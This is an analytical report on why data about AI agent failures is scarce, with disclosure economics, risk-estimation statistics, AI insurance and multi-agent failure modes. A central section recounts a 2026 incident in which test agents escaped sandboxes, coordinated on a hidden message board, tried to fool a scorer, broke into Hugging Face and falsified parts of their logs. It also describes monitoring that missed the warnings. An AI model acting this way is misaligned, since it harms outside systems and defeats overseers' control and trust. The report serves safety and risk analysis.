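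The companies may have acted lawfully. Their duty to disclose under securities law depends on whether the information is material, which means that a reasonable investor would be substantially likely to consider it important. For an uncertain event, a company considers both how likely it is and how large its effect would be. At the higher of its two error rates, the invented insurer would overpay by about $2.3 million a year. Zillow's charges were more than 130 times as large. If the insurer earned several billion dollars a year, it could reasonably conclude that investors would not care about the overpayments. But another insurer may need to know about the fault before it deploys the same kind of agent, even if the fault is immaterial to the first insurer's investors.

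The low rate also doesn't show how much companies keep secret, because all 307 incidents were already public. Chincholikar and Chawla drew them from a database that relies on published accounts, so failures that stayed inside a company could not enter the sample. They did not search press releases or earnings calls, where a company might have discussed an incident openly. To check their search, they read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents without a specific disclosure and found nothing they had missed, though with a sample that small the true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%. Seven disclosures were too few to tell whether companies disclose severe incidents more often.

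### Why a firm stays silent when its peers would benefit

Publishing a failure can lose a firm money even when the industry as a whole would gain. Suppose the insurer has found and repaired the invoice fault, and consider these invented figures. Publishing a full account would cost the insurer $200,000 in legal review, staff time and lost business, and would earn it goodwill worth $20,000. Another 100 firms run similar agents, and each would save $10,000 by avoiding the same fault, for a total of $1 million.

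For all 101 firms together, the account is worth $1,020,000 and costs $200,000, for a net gain of $820,000. The insurer itself would lose $180,000 by publishing it, so it doesn't publish. The other firms could each pay the insurer $1,800 to cover the loss and still be $8,200 better off. But they don't know that the insurer has anything to sell, they can't judge what the account is worth before reading it, and each would prefer to let the other 99 pay.

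Now suppose that each of the 101 firms has one such failure to report. If they all publish, each loses $180,000 from its own report and gains $1 million from the others, for a net gain of $820,000. But any single firm would do better by reading the other hundred reports and publishing nothing. This may explain why 85% of respondents in HiddenLayer's 2026 survey supported mandatory disclosure although 53% had withheld reports themselves. A firm can sensibly want a rule that binds everyone and still be unwilling to publish first, though HiddenLayer calls this "hypocrisy".

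### Why suspicion does not force disclosure

Some economists have argued that firms should end up disclosing voluntarily, because silence looks bad. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) sets out this "unraveling" argument and cites work by Milgrom from 1981. Suppose four insurers counted their agents' serious failures last year and found none, one, two and three. Customers know that each insurer has a count, but not what it is. The insurer with no failures publishes its count. Customers now assume that the other three had two failures on average, so the insurer with one failure gains by publishing too. The remaining two average two and a half, so the insurer with two failures also has a reason to publish. Customers can then infer that the last insurer had the most failures, so it gains nothing by staying silent.

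The argument fails if customers don't know whether an insurer has a count. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move the share price without changing what the firm will earn. One of his answers is that outsiders can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

An organisation that knows its agents have a fault can do better by keeping quiet, because customers cannot distinguish it from one that has not checked. Suppose that 100 insurers use agents and that half of the systems have a serious fault. Only half of the insurers monitor their agents well enough to know, and faults are equally common among those that monitor and those that don't. The 25 insurers that checked and found no fault say so, and the other 75 stay silent. Of the silent insurers, 25 know they have a fault, 25 have one without knowing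 it, and 25 have no fault but have not checked. A customer of a silent insurer should therefore put the chance of a fault at 50 in 75, or 67%. If the insurer admitted a fault, the customer would put it at 100%.

If 90 of the 100 insurers monitored their agents, 55 would stay silent, and 50 of those would have a fault. The customer's estimate that a silent insurer has a fault would rise to 91%, so silence would protect an insurer much less. Unnoticed failures therefore make it safer to withhold known ones, because customers cannot tell a firm that is hiding a failure from one that never checked. More monitoring would weaken this protection only if customers knew about it and could judge whether a firm that claimed to have found no fault had a reliable system or had searched carelessly.

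### When openness pays

Organisations also have some incentives to publish failures. Customers may trust an insurer more if it tells them about a failure, explains it and corrects it than if they read about it in a newspaper. A firm that publishes first can also describe the cause and the repair before others speculate. Anthropic, whose publications supplied almost half of METR's list of agent incidents, apparently believes that these benefits can outweigh the drawbacks, at least for a model developer.

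Firms also have a reason to publish because outsiders may discover what they withhold. Levi, Amir and Livne (2018) compared cyber attacks that firms disclosed with attacks that firms withheld and outsiders later discovered. Market value fell by about 0.7% in the month after a disclosure and by about 3.6% in the month of a discovery. Some of the difference reflects the severity of the attacks rather than a penalty for silence, because firms tended to withhold the more severe ones. They estimate that managers disclose an attack when investors already put its likelihood at 40%. They had to infer the extent of withholding from market reactions, because they couldn't observe attacks that never came to light.

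The drop after discovery was about five times as large as the drop after disclosure. At the same ratio, discovery would cost the invented insurer $1 million. Publishing would cost it $180,000 after subtracting the benefit, so silence is cheaper if the chance of discovery is below 18%. If discovery cost no more than publication, at $200,000, silence would be cheaper up to a chance of 90%. The chance of discovery is probably below both thresholds for a misread invoice that no claimant has reason to mention. It is much higher when an agent deletes a customer's database, which is consistent with how prominent such deletions are in the public record.

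More leaks would not necessarily produce more openness. Schaefer (2022) modelled a manager whose private information may leak to investors. A higher chance of a leak makes bad news harder to hide, but it also makes investors more confident that there was nothing to hide when no leak appears. The share price is then higher if the manager stays silent and nothing leaks, which gives the manager more reason to keep quiet. The threat of a leak is most effective at encouraging disclosure when managers care about the short-term share price. A manager who cares about the long-term price can stay silent at first and disclose later if something leaks.

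## Did the publicly reported agent attack of July 2026 end the shortage of data?

The attack ended the shortage for one kind of failure, since anyone can now read in detail how a large group of experimental agents went wrong inside the company that built them. The attack did much less for organisations that want to know how often ordinary business agents fail, because it gave the companies that use such agents little new reason to publish data on failures.

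### From the first messages to the published reports

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to keep them away from the internet and from one another. It also switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to see the most the models could do. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and return a piece of text, the flag, as proof.

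On 8 July some of the agents reached the internet and began leaving messages for each other in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

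Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate their own agents, and a day later they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies linked the break-in to OpenAI's agents by comparing records.

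OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July and described the agents' message board at a security conference on 5 August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), a 37-page technical report followed on 26 August, along with a 91-page analysis by the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board up to 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. An "agent" here is one run of a model on one task, and OpenAI had started tens of thousands of these runs. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a single research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which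 is publicly available.

### What the agents appeared to be pursuing

The agents initially appeared to be trying to steal answers. Fortune (2026) reported in late July, drawing on Hugging Face's post-mortem, that they had been searching the company's datasets for solutions that would let them pass the test.

Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' reasoning text, came to a different view. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents could produce correct flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and their reasoning text shows that they expected an automated scorer to check whether they had used the intended flaw. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool this scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still lists looking up solutions as a primary driver, though it also describes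 agents that continued the attack days after they had the right flag. OpenAI's actual scorer did not check for the intended flaw, so the attack could not have raised the agents' scores.

A developer trying to prevent a repeat might hide the answers better if they believed the first account. That would do nothing about agents that already had the answers.

The agents also had no honest way to succeed at many of the tasks. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier things the longer they worked.

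OpenAI's technical report traces the pattern back to a much more ordinary task. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, but OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible because the agent had no internet access. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried and failed to get online through the package service. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note in the same service asking whether anyone had it.

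### How the agents influenced one another

In the clearest example of influence, an agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped after noting in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. OpenAI reports that another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on, although the second had no authority to give it.

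One agent acted as an organiser. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents they picked at random, nine had worked on something that came from it, directly or through other agents. It also appointed recruiters, which persuaded agents that had nearly used up their budgets to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but might help the others.

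During the main phase of the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board took part. In their reasoning text, they often acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Wijk and colleagues think the agents joined because they expected the group's research to be useful and generally tended to help other agents. OpenAI believes the unauthorised messages began as a side effect of training in which agents were supposed to work together. That explanation is plausible, but the outside investigators did not examine the training.

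A minority of the agents refused. Some read the board and left it alone, and a few took destructive steps to stop others from transferring private data.

The agents also had trouble telling who had written what. On 13 July one of them reported that it had accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

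### Why OpenAI noticed so late

OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) makes this its main point, and the technical report supplies the details:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
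| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity brought down the package service, and responders found that it had been taken over | Staff closed the known security holes, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |

In June and July, people dealt with the immediate technical fault. At each stage someone in the company knew about the message board, but that information did not reach the people who could have connected the events. The agents were online again by 8 July.

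OpenAI also had software that reads agents' reasoning text for signs of trouble. It covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, and those who received one on 27 June let the test continue. OpenAI has since changed its default for the most severe alerts, so responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

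### What the outside investigators could and could not see

Wijk and colleagues saw far more than outsiders normally do. They spent six days at OpenAI, spoke in some depth with nine researchers and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning text. They took no payment. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After OpenAI supplied a broader set, they revised their report substantially. They estimate that they eventually had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the main week.

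However, OpenAI set the period and agreed the seven questions with the investigators in advance. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. The investigators were allowed to say whether it had removed anything important. They identified some important removals, including one about how the research model was trained, and reported no others. They could not run that model themselves.

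No team could read all the material in six days, so Wijk and colleagues searched and summarised it with agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 in credits from OpenAI. Agents built on the same model had taken part in the attack. The analysis agents made mistakes that went uncaught for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators did not catch the analysis agents lying but could not rule it out.

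In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had successfully falsified part of the record of what they did. Every case that Wijk and colleagues found was a small and obvious test, and they saw no agent succeed in deleting its history afterwards. Still, this is a step in a worrying direction, because METR's earlier list of 44 incidents contained no agent that had effectively erased evidence from its logs.

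One reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, objected that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR also wants investigators to go further and examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

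### Other disclosures by developers

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed incidents that summer, though according to Lowenstein none appeared to come from ordinary commercial use. However, OpenAI's batch of 53 image uploads did involve material from users.

When a developer releases cases in a batch like this, a chart by publication date shows a sudden jump, even if the cases happened over many months. In the July attack, the delay between event and disclosure varied greatly. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in five days after it began. The first note between agents, on 12 May, harmed nobody outside OpenAI, and the public learned of the message board 85 days later. The August report also described a repository that agents in separate research had created on Hugging Face without permission on 26 May, though OpenAI found no connection between this and the July attack.

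A large public failure can therefore reveal older, smaller ones, because investigators have to explain what led up to it. Without the attack, the May spreadsheet would probably have stayed internal.

### Whether the prediction came true

In July 2025 Reid and colleagues expected public reports to remain scarce until a system failed spectacularly in public. They did not define "spectacularly" or say how many reports would end the scarcity, so their prediction is hard to refute. The agents that deleted Replit's and PocketOS's databases made news around the world but did not prompt businesses in general to open their records. The shortage outlasted those failures, which counts against the prediction if they were spectacular. If they were not, the July 2026 attack is its first good test.

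The prediction looks fairly accurate for developers. Just over five weeks after admitting its involvement, OpenAI published a report that described warnings it had missed and internal failures going back to May, and included extracts from its agents' reasoning. Experts hired to assist its outside lawyers had helped with the investigation, an arrangement that often produces no written report after a cyber attack. The attack may not explain all of the new openness, since Anthropic, for example, describes failures in the system cards it issues with its models whether or not there has been a scandal.

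The case also fits the idea that organisations disclose failures when silence no longer benefits them. Hugging Face had already gone public and had an OpenAI server's name in its records, so OpenAI could hardly expect to keep its role secret. For the hypothetical insurer, silence cost less as long as the chance of discovery stayed below 18%, and nothing that happened in July makes a claimant more likely to report an overpayment. The attack gave developers with dangerous models, and perhaps companies whose agents attack outsiders, more reason to disclose, but most business failures are of a very different kind.

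On 10 August 2026, Reid and colleagues still described data on real agent failures, contained or not, as scarce, and again expected reputational concerns to keep it scarce. The detailed reports came out 16 days later, so this wasn't a judgement on them. But Reid and colleagues wanted a collection of the subtle, unexpected failures that organisations regularly discover in their own deployments, and one laboratory's account of its own research environment doesn't provide that.

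So the prediction that a spectacular failure would end the shortage of data was roughly right for developers. Companies that deploy agents in ordinary business still have too little data on real failures.

### What the insurer can use

The insurer can't use the July figures as failure rates. About 58% of the agents on the message board joined the attack, but they were reading the same messages and nearly all ran on the same model, so this was one event rather than 700 independent ones. Their task was to break into software, and they had far larger budgets than anyone would give an agent that reads invoices. OpenAI later tested how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. An insurer that uses its own software and instructions may not get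 the same protection.

How the failure developed is more useful. The spreadsheet agent went wrong because it could neither finish its task nor stop. The insurer's intake agent will be in a similar position when a claim arrives with an unreadable invoice and the form requires an amount. It probably won't attack anything, but it may invent a figure. The insurer can let the agent return the claim to a person and make sure no performance measure penalises it for doing so.

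The insurer's system has an equivalent of the "GO" message too. If the assessment agent writes "approved, pay today", the payment agent may treat that as permission even when the claim needed an employee's approval. The insurer could have the payment software check for the employee's approval in a record that no agent can write to.

OpenAI's agents also communicated through a service that nobody had intended as a link between them. A diagram of the insurer's system would show two handoffs per claim, but if all three agents can write to the same document store, they have another channel not shown in the diagram. If the insurer tests its agents before launch, it should monitor the tests as closely as the live system and name someone who can stop them when an alert comes in.

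## What does missing incident data do to a risk estimate?

Even after the disclosures of summer 2026, the insurer can't tell how often agents like its own fail. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of uses. The public collections include only published failures, so their failure counts are unreliable, and they don't record how often agents are used.

### From reports to failures

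The number of reports depends on three quantities:

expected reports = uses × failure rate × probability that somebody reports a failure

Manifold's ledger has six incidents in which several agents coordinated. Six reports imply about 12 incidents if organisations publish half of them, or about 600 if they publish 1%. Chance also affects such a small count, since six independent incidents are compatible with a long-run average of anything from about two to 13. This uncertainty is much smaller than the fifty-fold difference between 12 and 600.

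Suppose other insurers' agents had processed a million claims and six misread invoices had become public. If half of the failures were reported, the true rate would be 12 in a million, and the insurer would expect one misread invoice about every eight months. If 1% were reported, it would expect six a month and lose $56,700. In practice, the insurer knows neither the share of failures reported nor the number of claims the other agents processed.

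Some industries know roughly how likely an incident is to be reported. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. In healthcare, voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Nobody seems to have estimated what share of incidents involving AI agents is reported.

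*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares how fast incidents and usage grew. Its incident index combines AI Incident Database entries, lawsuits, and enforcement figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its usage index combines user numbers, message and token counts, and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index grew almost fourfold and the usage index about nineteenfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Leaving out any one data series still gave a fall of between 69% and 89%.

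This is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't show whether AI became more reliable, because reports per use equal the failure rate multiplied by the reporting probability. An 80% fall could mean that failures became rarer, or that the share of failures people reported fell by that much. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting in the AI Incident Database is growing. They had only three yearly data points, mostly about consumer products, and don't claim to have found an absolute rate. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has a commercial interest in AI being insurable.

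### What 300 clean tests prove

In its own tests, the insurer at least knows both the number of failures and the number of tests. Suppose it runs 300 test claims and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set this chance to 5% and solve for *p* to find the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with that result. The answer is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximate 95% upper bound is called the rule of three.

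For 300 clean tests the bound is 1%. At 10,000 claims a month, the insurer could still have 100 failures a month.

The true rate may be much lower, but the tests can't show that. With the two error rates from the invoice example, 300 tests would find no errors 97% of the time if the rate were one in 10,000, and 55% of the time if it were one in 500. The insurer could therefore easily find no errors in testing and then lose $189,000 a month at the higher rate. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, it would need 30,000 tests without an error, which would take 2,500 hours if an employee spent five minutes checking each result.

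The rule also assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real claims and that the testers would notice a failure. If the 300 claims are 30 invoices, each in ten slightly different versions, the bound may be closer to 10%.

A lack of public reports is much weaker evidence of safety than a lack of test failures. If agents had processed a million claims with no published failure, and 1% of failures normally became public, the bound on the failure rate would be three in 10,000, or three failures a month for the insurer. If nobody would ever publish such a failure, there would be no bound. An organisation can allow for some of this uncertainty with a safety factor, or update its estimate during a pilot.

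### Five checkers with the same blind spot

Suppose the insurer adds five checking agents, each of which compares the intake agent's record with the original invoice and misses 5% of the errors. If their misses are independent, all five miss the same error about three times in 10 million (0.05 to the fifth power). With 20 misread invoices a month, that would happen about once every 13,000 years.

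Suppose that a fifth of each checker's misses are errors that all five miss, perhaps because they run on the same model and it overlooks the same faint decimal point. All five then miss about 1% of errors (a fifth of 5%), and a misread invoice gets through every five months. This is a common-cause failure, in which several components fail together because they share a flaw. The insurer had the right figure for every checker and still underestimated the joint failure rate by a factor of more than 30,000. Adding more checkers of the same kind would hardly help, since just two would get the joint rate down to about 1.2%.

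To avoid this mistake, the insurer needs data on how often its agents fail together. Agents built on similar models can be vulnerable to the same inputs, a problem Reid and colleagues call "monoculture collapse." Experiments can measure how much models' errors overlap. The insurer could also plant 300 errors in test claims. If the five checkers missed the same errors as often as in the example, all five would miss about three of the planted errors.

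The public record helps little here because few disclosures name the exact model and version. The same problem affects whole industries. Trout and colleagues estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold more than 80% of the business market, so one faulty update could affect thousands of companies. They note that the danger is reduced because suppliers offer several families of models and most application developers keep a backup from another supplier. Still, a year without serious trouble at 1,000 firms using the same model is much weaker evidence than 1,000 independent trials, because all the firms could share a flaw that only a rare kind of input triggers.

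### How quickly the records age

A failure rate applies to a particular combination of model, prompt, tools and incoming work. When one of these changes, the old rate may no longer hold. In 2025, for example, OpenAI changed GPT-4o to be more agreeable and reversed the change a week later because many users found the model sycophantic. A failure count from that week would be a poor guide to the model's failure rate before or after.

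This makes the rule of three harder to apply. The insurer needs three months to process 30,000 claims. If its supplier updates the model every month, the insurer never processes more than about 10,000 claims on one version, and even a month with no failures only bounds the failure rate at three in 10,000. The insurer can combine the months only by assuming that the updates didn't change the failure rate, which is what it wanted to find out.

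Other companies' records are older still. The median time between an agent's first harmful action and disclosure is 70 days, so the agent may have a new model by the time anyone reads about it. An old record can also make a system look worse than it is, because the supplier may have fixed the fault. Trout and colleagues think that AI loss data stops being useful within months. They estimate that it takes about eight months to develop and deploy an agent system and learn from its use, compared with about ten years for cars.

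Severity figures should stay accurate for longer than failure rates. The misread invoice costs the insurer $9,450 whichever model misread it, and the insurer can use the cost of similar mistakes by human staff as a guide. But if the insurer later lets the payment agent approve larger claims, the old losses will understate what a mistake can cost.

### Why the reported failures aren't typical

If every kind of failure had the same chance of being reported, the public record would be too small but would still show the right proportions. In practice a deleted database is much more likely to make the news than a misread invoice. Here is an invented industry with 1,000 failures:

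| | Deleted databases | Misread invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Actual failures | 10 | 990 |
| Chance of becoming public | 50% | 0.5% |
| Public reports | 5 | About 5 |
| Loss per failure | $1 million | $9,450 |

Half of the public reports are about deletions, although deletions are only 1% of the failures. The average loss in the reports is about $505,000, while the true average is about $19,400. Misread invoices account for 48% of the total loss but only about 1% of the loss in the reports. A manager who relied on the reports would probably spend the whole budget on protecting databases.

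The bias can also go the other way. Levi and colleagues found that firms tended to withhold information about their more severe cyber attacks, so the worst failures may be missing as well as the trivial ones. Nobody can correct the average without knowing which effect is stronger.

Reported causes also depend on where the reports come from. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) cites a study by the broker Gallagher in which patent and copyright claims made up 23% of AI lawsuits. Patent and copyright owners have a legal claim and often the money to pursue it. Nobody sues when an agent misreads an invoice and overpays an insurance claim, so someone who studied only lawsuits would miss that kind of error.

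### How insurers cope with thin loss data

Insurers that cover AI failures must price this uncertainty or refuse the risk. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists six conditions for a risk to be insurable. One is that insurers can assess the probability and severity of a loss, which is hard when data is scarce. Another is that losses are independent, which lets an insurer spread them over many customers, but shared models threaten that independence.

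Much of the existing insurance cover for AI losses is accidental. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that the policy neither mentions nor excludes AI (*AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times). The law firm Jones Day argues in *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) that many traditional policies should still pay for AI losses.

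Insurers have begun to close this gap with exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many US insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for several other kinds of liability cover. In July 2026, a Verisk vice president who had helped write the standard forms told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting the optional exclusions. Hindustan Times reports that Verisk is considering further exclusions for agents, while Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has called excluding AI a "backward step" and will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer insists on it.

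Verisk's exclusions concern bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation, so they don't affect an overpaid claim. A customer's lawsuit over a wrongly refused claim would more likely fall under the insurer's professional liability policy, where an exclusion like Berkley's could apply. However, National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* points out that a very broad definition of AI could make an exclusion ambiguous, and courts interpret ambiguity against the insurer.

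Insurers that explicitly cover AI keep their limits low. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for model errors, and Trout and colleagues think the largest deployments will need ten to a hundred times as much. Policies usually also have a lower limit for each claim. In an example from Trout's earlier article *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a company has a $5 million limit per claim, and the insurer pays at most that much in total even if a single breach leads to 50 lawsuits. The per-claim limit matters for agents because an AI system can repeat one mistake across a company's whole customer base before anyone notices, as National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* warns.

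Some insurers set prices using tests in place of the missing loss records. Armilla, a specialist in AI cover, tests a model for vulnerabilities before agreeing to insure it and refuses some uses, such as medical diagnosis (Newsmax, *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?*, 2026). Trout and colleagues recommend using realistic tests to estimate the probability of failure and deliberate attacks on the system to estimate the worst losses, then scaling the premium by how much the customer uses its agents. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) similarly proposes calculating losses from agents' observed behaviour. These methods have the advantage of measuring the current system, but the rule of three also applies to an underwriter's tests.

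Insurers have priced a new technology well with little data before. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers once expected a serious incident about every 400 reactor-years, while a government report at the time estimated one every 20,000. A later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude. The insurers relied heavily on engineers and inspections. But reactors of a given design run for decades, so inspection findings stayed valid for much longer than tests of today's agents will.

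Certification is another substitute. AIUC's standard for agents, AIUC-1, requires companies to reach set scores in tests repeated every quarter. The broader standard ISO 42001 requires reliability testing but sets no pass mark. Trout and colleagues disclose their connection to AIUC-1 and accept that a certificate isn't enough to set a price. A certified agent that trades shares can do far more damage than one that summarises documents inside a law firm, even if both use the same model.

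### What a single case can still teach

An organisation may be able to learn from one well-explained failure without knowing how common it is, so incident data can be useful even when it can't support a risk estimate. CSET describes how investigative boards in transport look for the root causes of individual accidents and base safety measures on them. Anaesthetists in the United States learned from malpractice claims, which can't supply a complication rate because they leave out the operations that went well. Trout and colleagues credit the programme that analysed these claims with helping to cut deaths from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, though other improvements in medicine probably contributed.

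The reply is right about identifying risks and cheap repairs. Wu's account of an error message that turned into a confident news analysis is reason enough for the insurer to keep error messages out of claim records. Suppose an automatic check of invoice totals costs $500 a month and catches every misread invoice. It pays for itself if it prevents one $9,450 overpayment every 19 months, or about one in 190,000 claims. The insurer can be fairly confident that its agents fail more often than that, so it doesn't need a precise rate to justify the check.

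The insurer needs an estimate of the agent's error rate before it decides on an expensive control. Having an employee check every claim, at $5 each, would cost $50,000 a month. That would pay for itself only if the agent misread more than about one invoice in 1,900. If the rate is one in 500, the insurer should hire the staff, but if it is one in 10,000, most of the money would be wasted. Three hundred tests without an error are compatible with both rates, so they can't settle the decision.

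## Which failures between agents should an organisation expect?

An organisation that connects agents should expect errors to pass from one agent to the next, details to get lost at handoffs, and agents built on similar models to make the same mistakes. Researchers have measured all of these, and shared mistakes persist in models released in 2026. Agents also tend to give in to a majority, though it is unclear how often this matters in business. Reid and colleagues' 2025 list of failure modes includes two others for which the evidence is mostly examples: agents misjudging what other agents know, and agents having conflicting goals.

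| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Most exposed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One agent's error becomes the next agent's input | Any chain of agents; an orchestrator's errors can reach every delegate |
| Communication failure | An agent misreads an incomplete or ambiguous message | All three, especially those without a central coordinator |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents on similar models fail on the same input | All three; a swarm loses most, because it relies on different points of view |
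| Conformity bias | Agents adopt another agent's error and reinforce it | Swarms and departmental agents |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent acts on wrong assumptions about what others know or will do | Swarms and departmental agents |
| Mixed motives | Agents meet their own targets at the organisation's expense | Departmental agents |

The exposure ratings are Reid and colleagues' judgement and don't come from measurements.

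### How one misread number spreads

Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical manufacturer that uses four agents to plan its supply chain. The forecasting agent misreads a bar chart and predicts demand of 105,000 units instead of 10,500. The procurement agent orders materials for that many units and pays extra for fast delivery. The planning agent receives the forecast along with confirmation that the materials are on their way, so it reorganises the factory and books overtime. The logistics agent books trucks and reserves warehouse space in three states. By the time a manager notices, the company has committed millions.

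The error spreads because each agent accepts its input without checking whether it is plausible. It also looks better supported as it spreads, because the materials order seems to be further evidence of high demand, even though the procurement agent derived it from the same forecast.

Even very reliable agents produce many failures in a long chain. Suppose ten agents each complete one step of a task, each step succeeds 98% of the time, and a single error spoils the result. If errors are independent, about 82% of tasks succeed (0.98¹⁰). If the errors all fell on the same difficult tasks, 98% would succeed, and if no two errors fell on the same task, 80% would. Unless errors cluster heavily, the length of the chain therefore accounts for most of the difference between one agent and ten.

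Error-checking changes the result substantially if the checks are good. The figures below assume that errors are independent and that every error caught is successfully repaired.

| Error-checking | Tasks that succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Later agents happen to correct a tenth of the errors | 83% |
| A check after every step catches half | 90% |
| A check after every step catches 90% | 98% |
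| One check at the end catches 90% of the failed tasks | 98% |

The single check at the end does as well as the ten along the way, but it comes too late if an earlier step has already paid a supplier. However, if each of the ten checks wrongly stops 2% of correct work, about 18% of correct tasks will be held up at least once.

An organisation shouldn't count on later agents to correct many earlier errors without a dedicated check. Reid and colleagues cite Barrak's study of a chain with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan in the first step was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

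A cascade also occurred in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when one, running on OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked another agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, to find the list. That agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, although humans repeatedly told them there was no list. Using models from different companies did not prevent the cascade.

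These were 2025 models, but cascades still occurred in 2026. The error messages that became a confident news analysis in Wu's assistant spread in much the same way. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (May 2026) describes another case, in which agents working in sequence settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier agents had found any substantial evidence.

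### What gets lost at a handoff

Communication between agents can fail even when the message is accurate and neither agent has made an error by its own standards. In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, an agent that manages an electricity grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger but still fragile. A second agent, which writes public announcements, takes the word to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power as normal. The surge in demand causes another blackout.

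*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of failures between agents. They collected 1,642 traces from seven open-source multi-agent systems that wrote software, solved mathematics problems or carried out general assistant tasks. Depending on the system, between 41% and 86.7% of tasks failed.

To find out why, six experts read 150 of the traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each. They defined 14 kinds of failure, and three annotators refined the definitions until they largely agreed on how to apply them. The result is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). OpenAI's model o1 then labelled the full collection. When checked against the experts' labels, it found 77% of the failures they had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported were correct.

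| Category | Share of labelled failures | Most common kinds |
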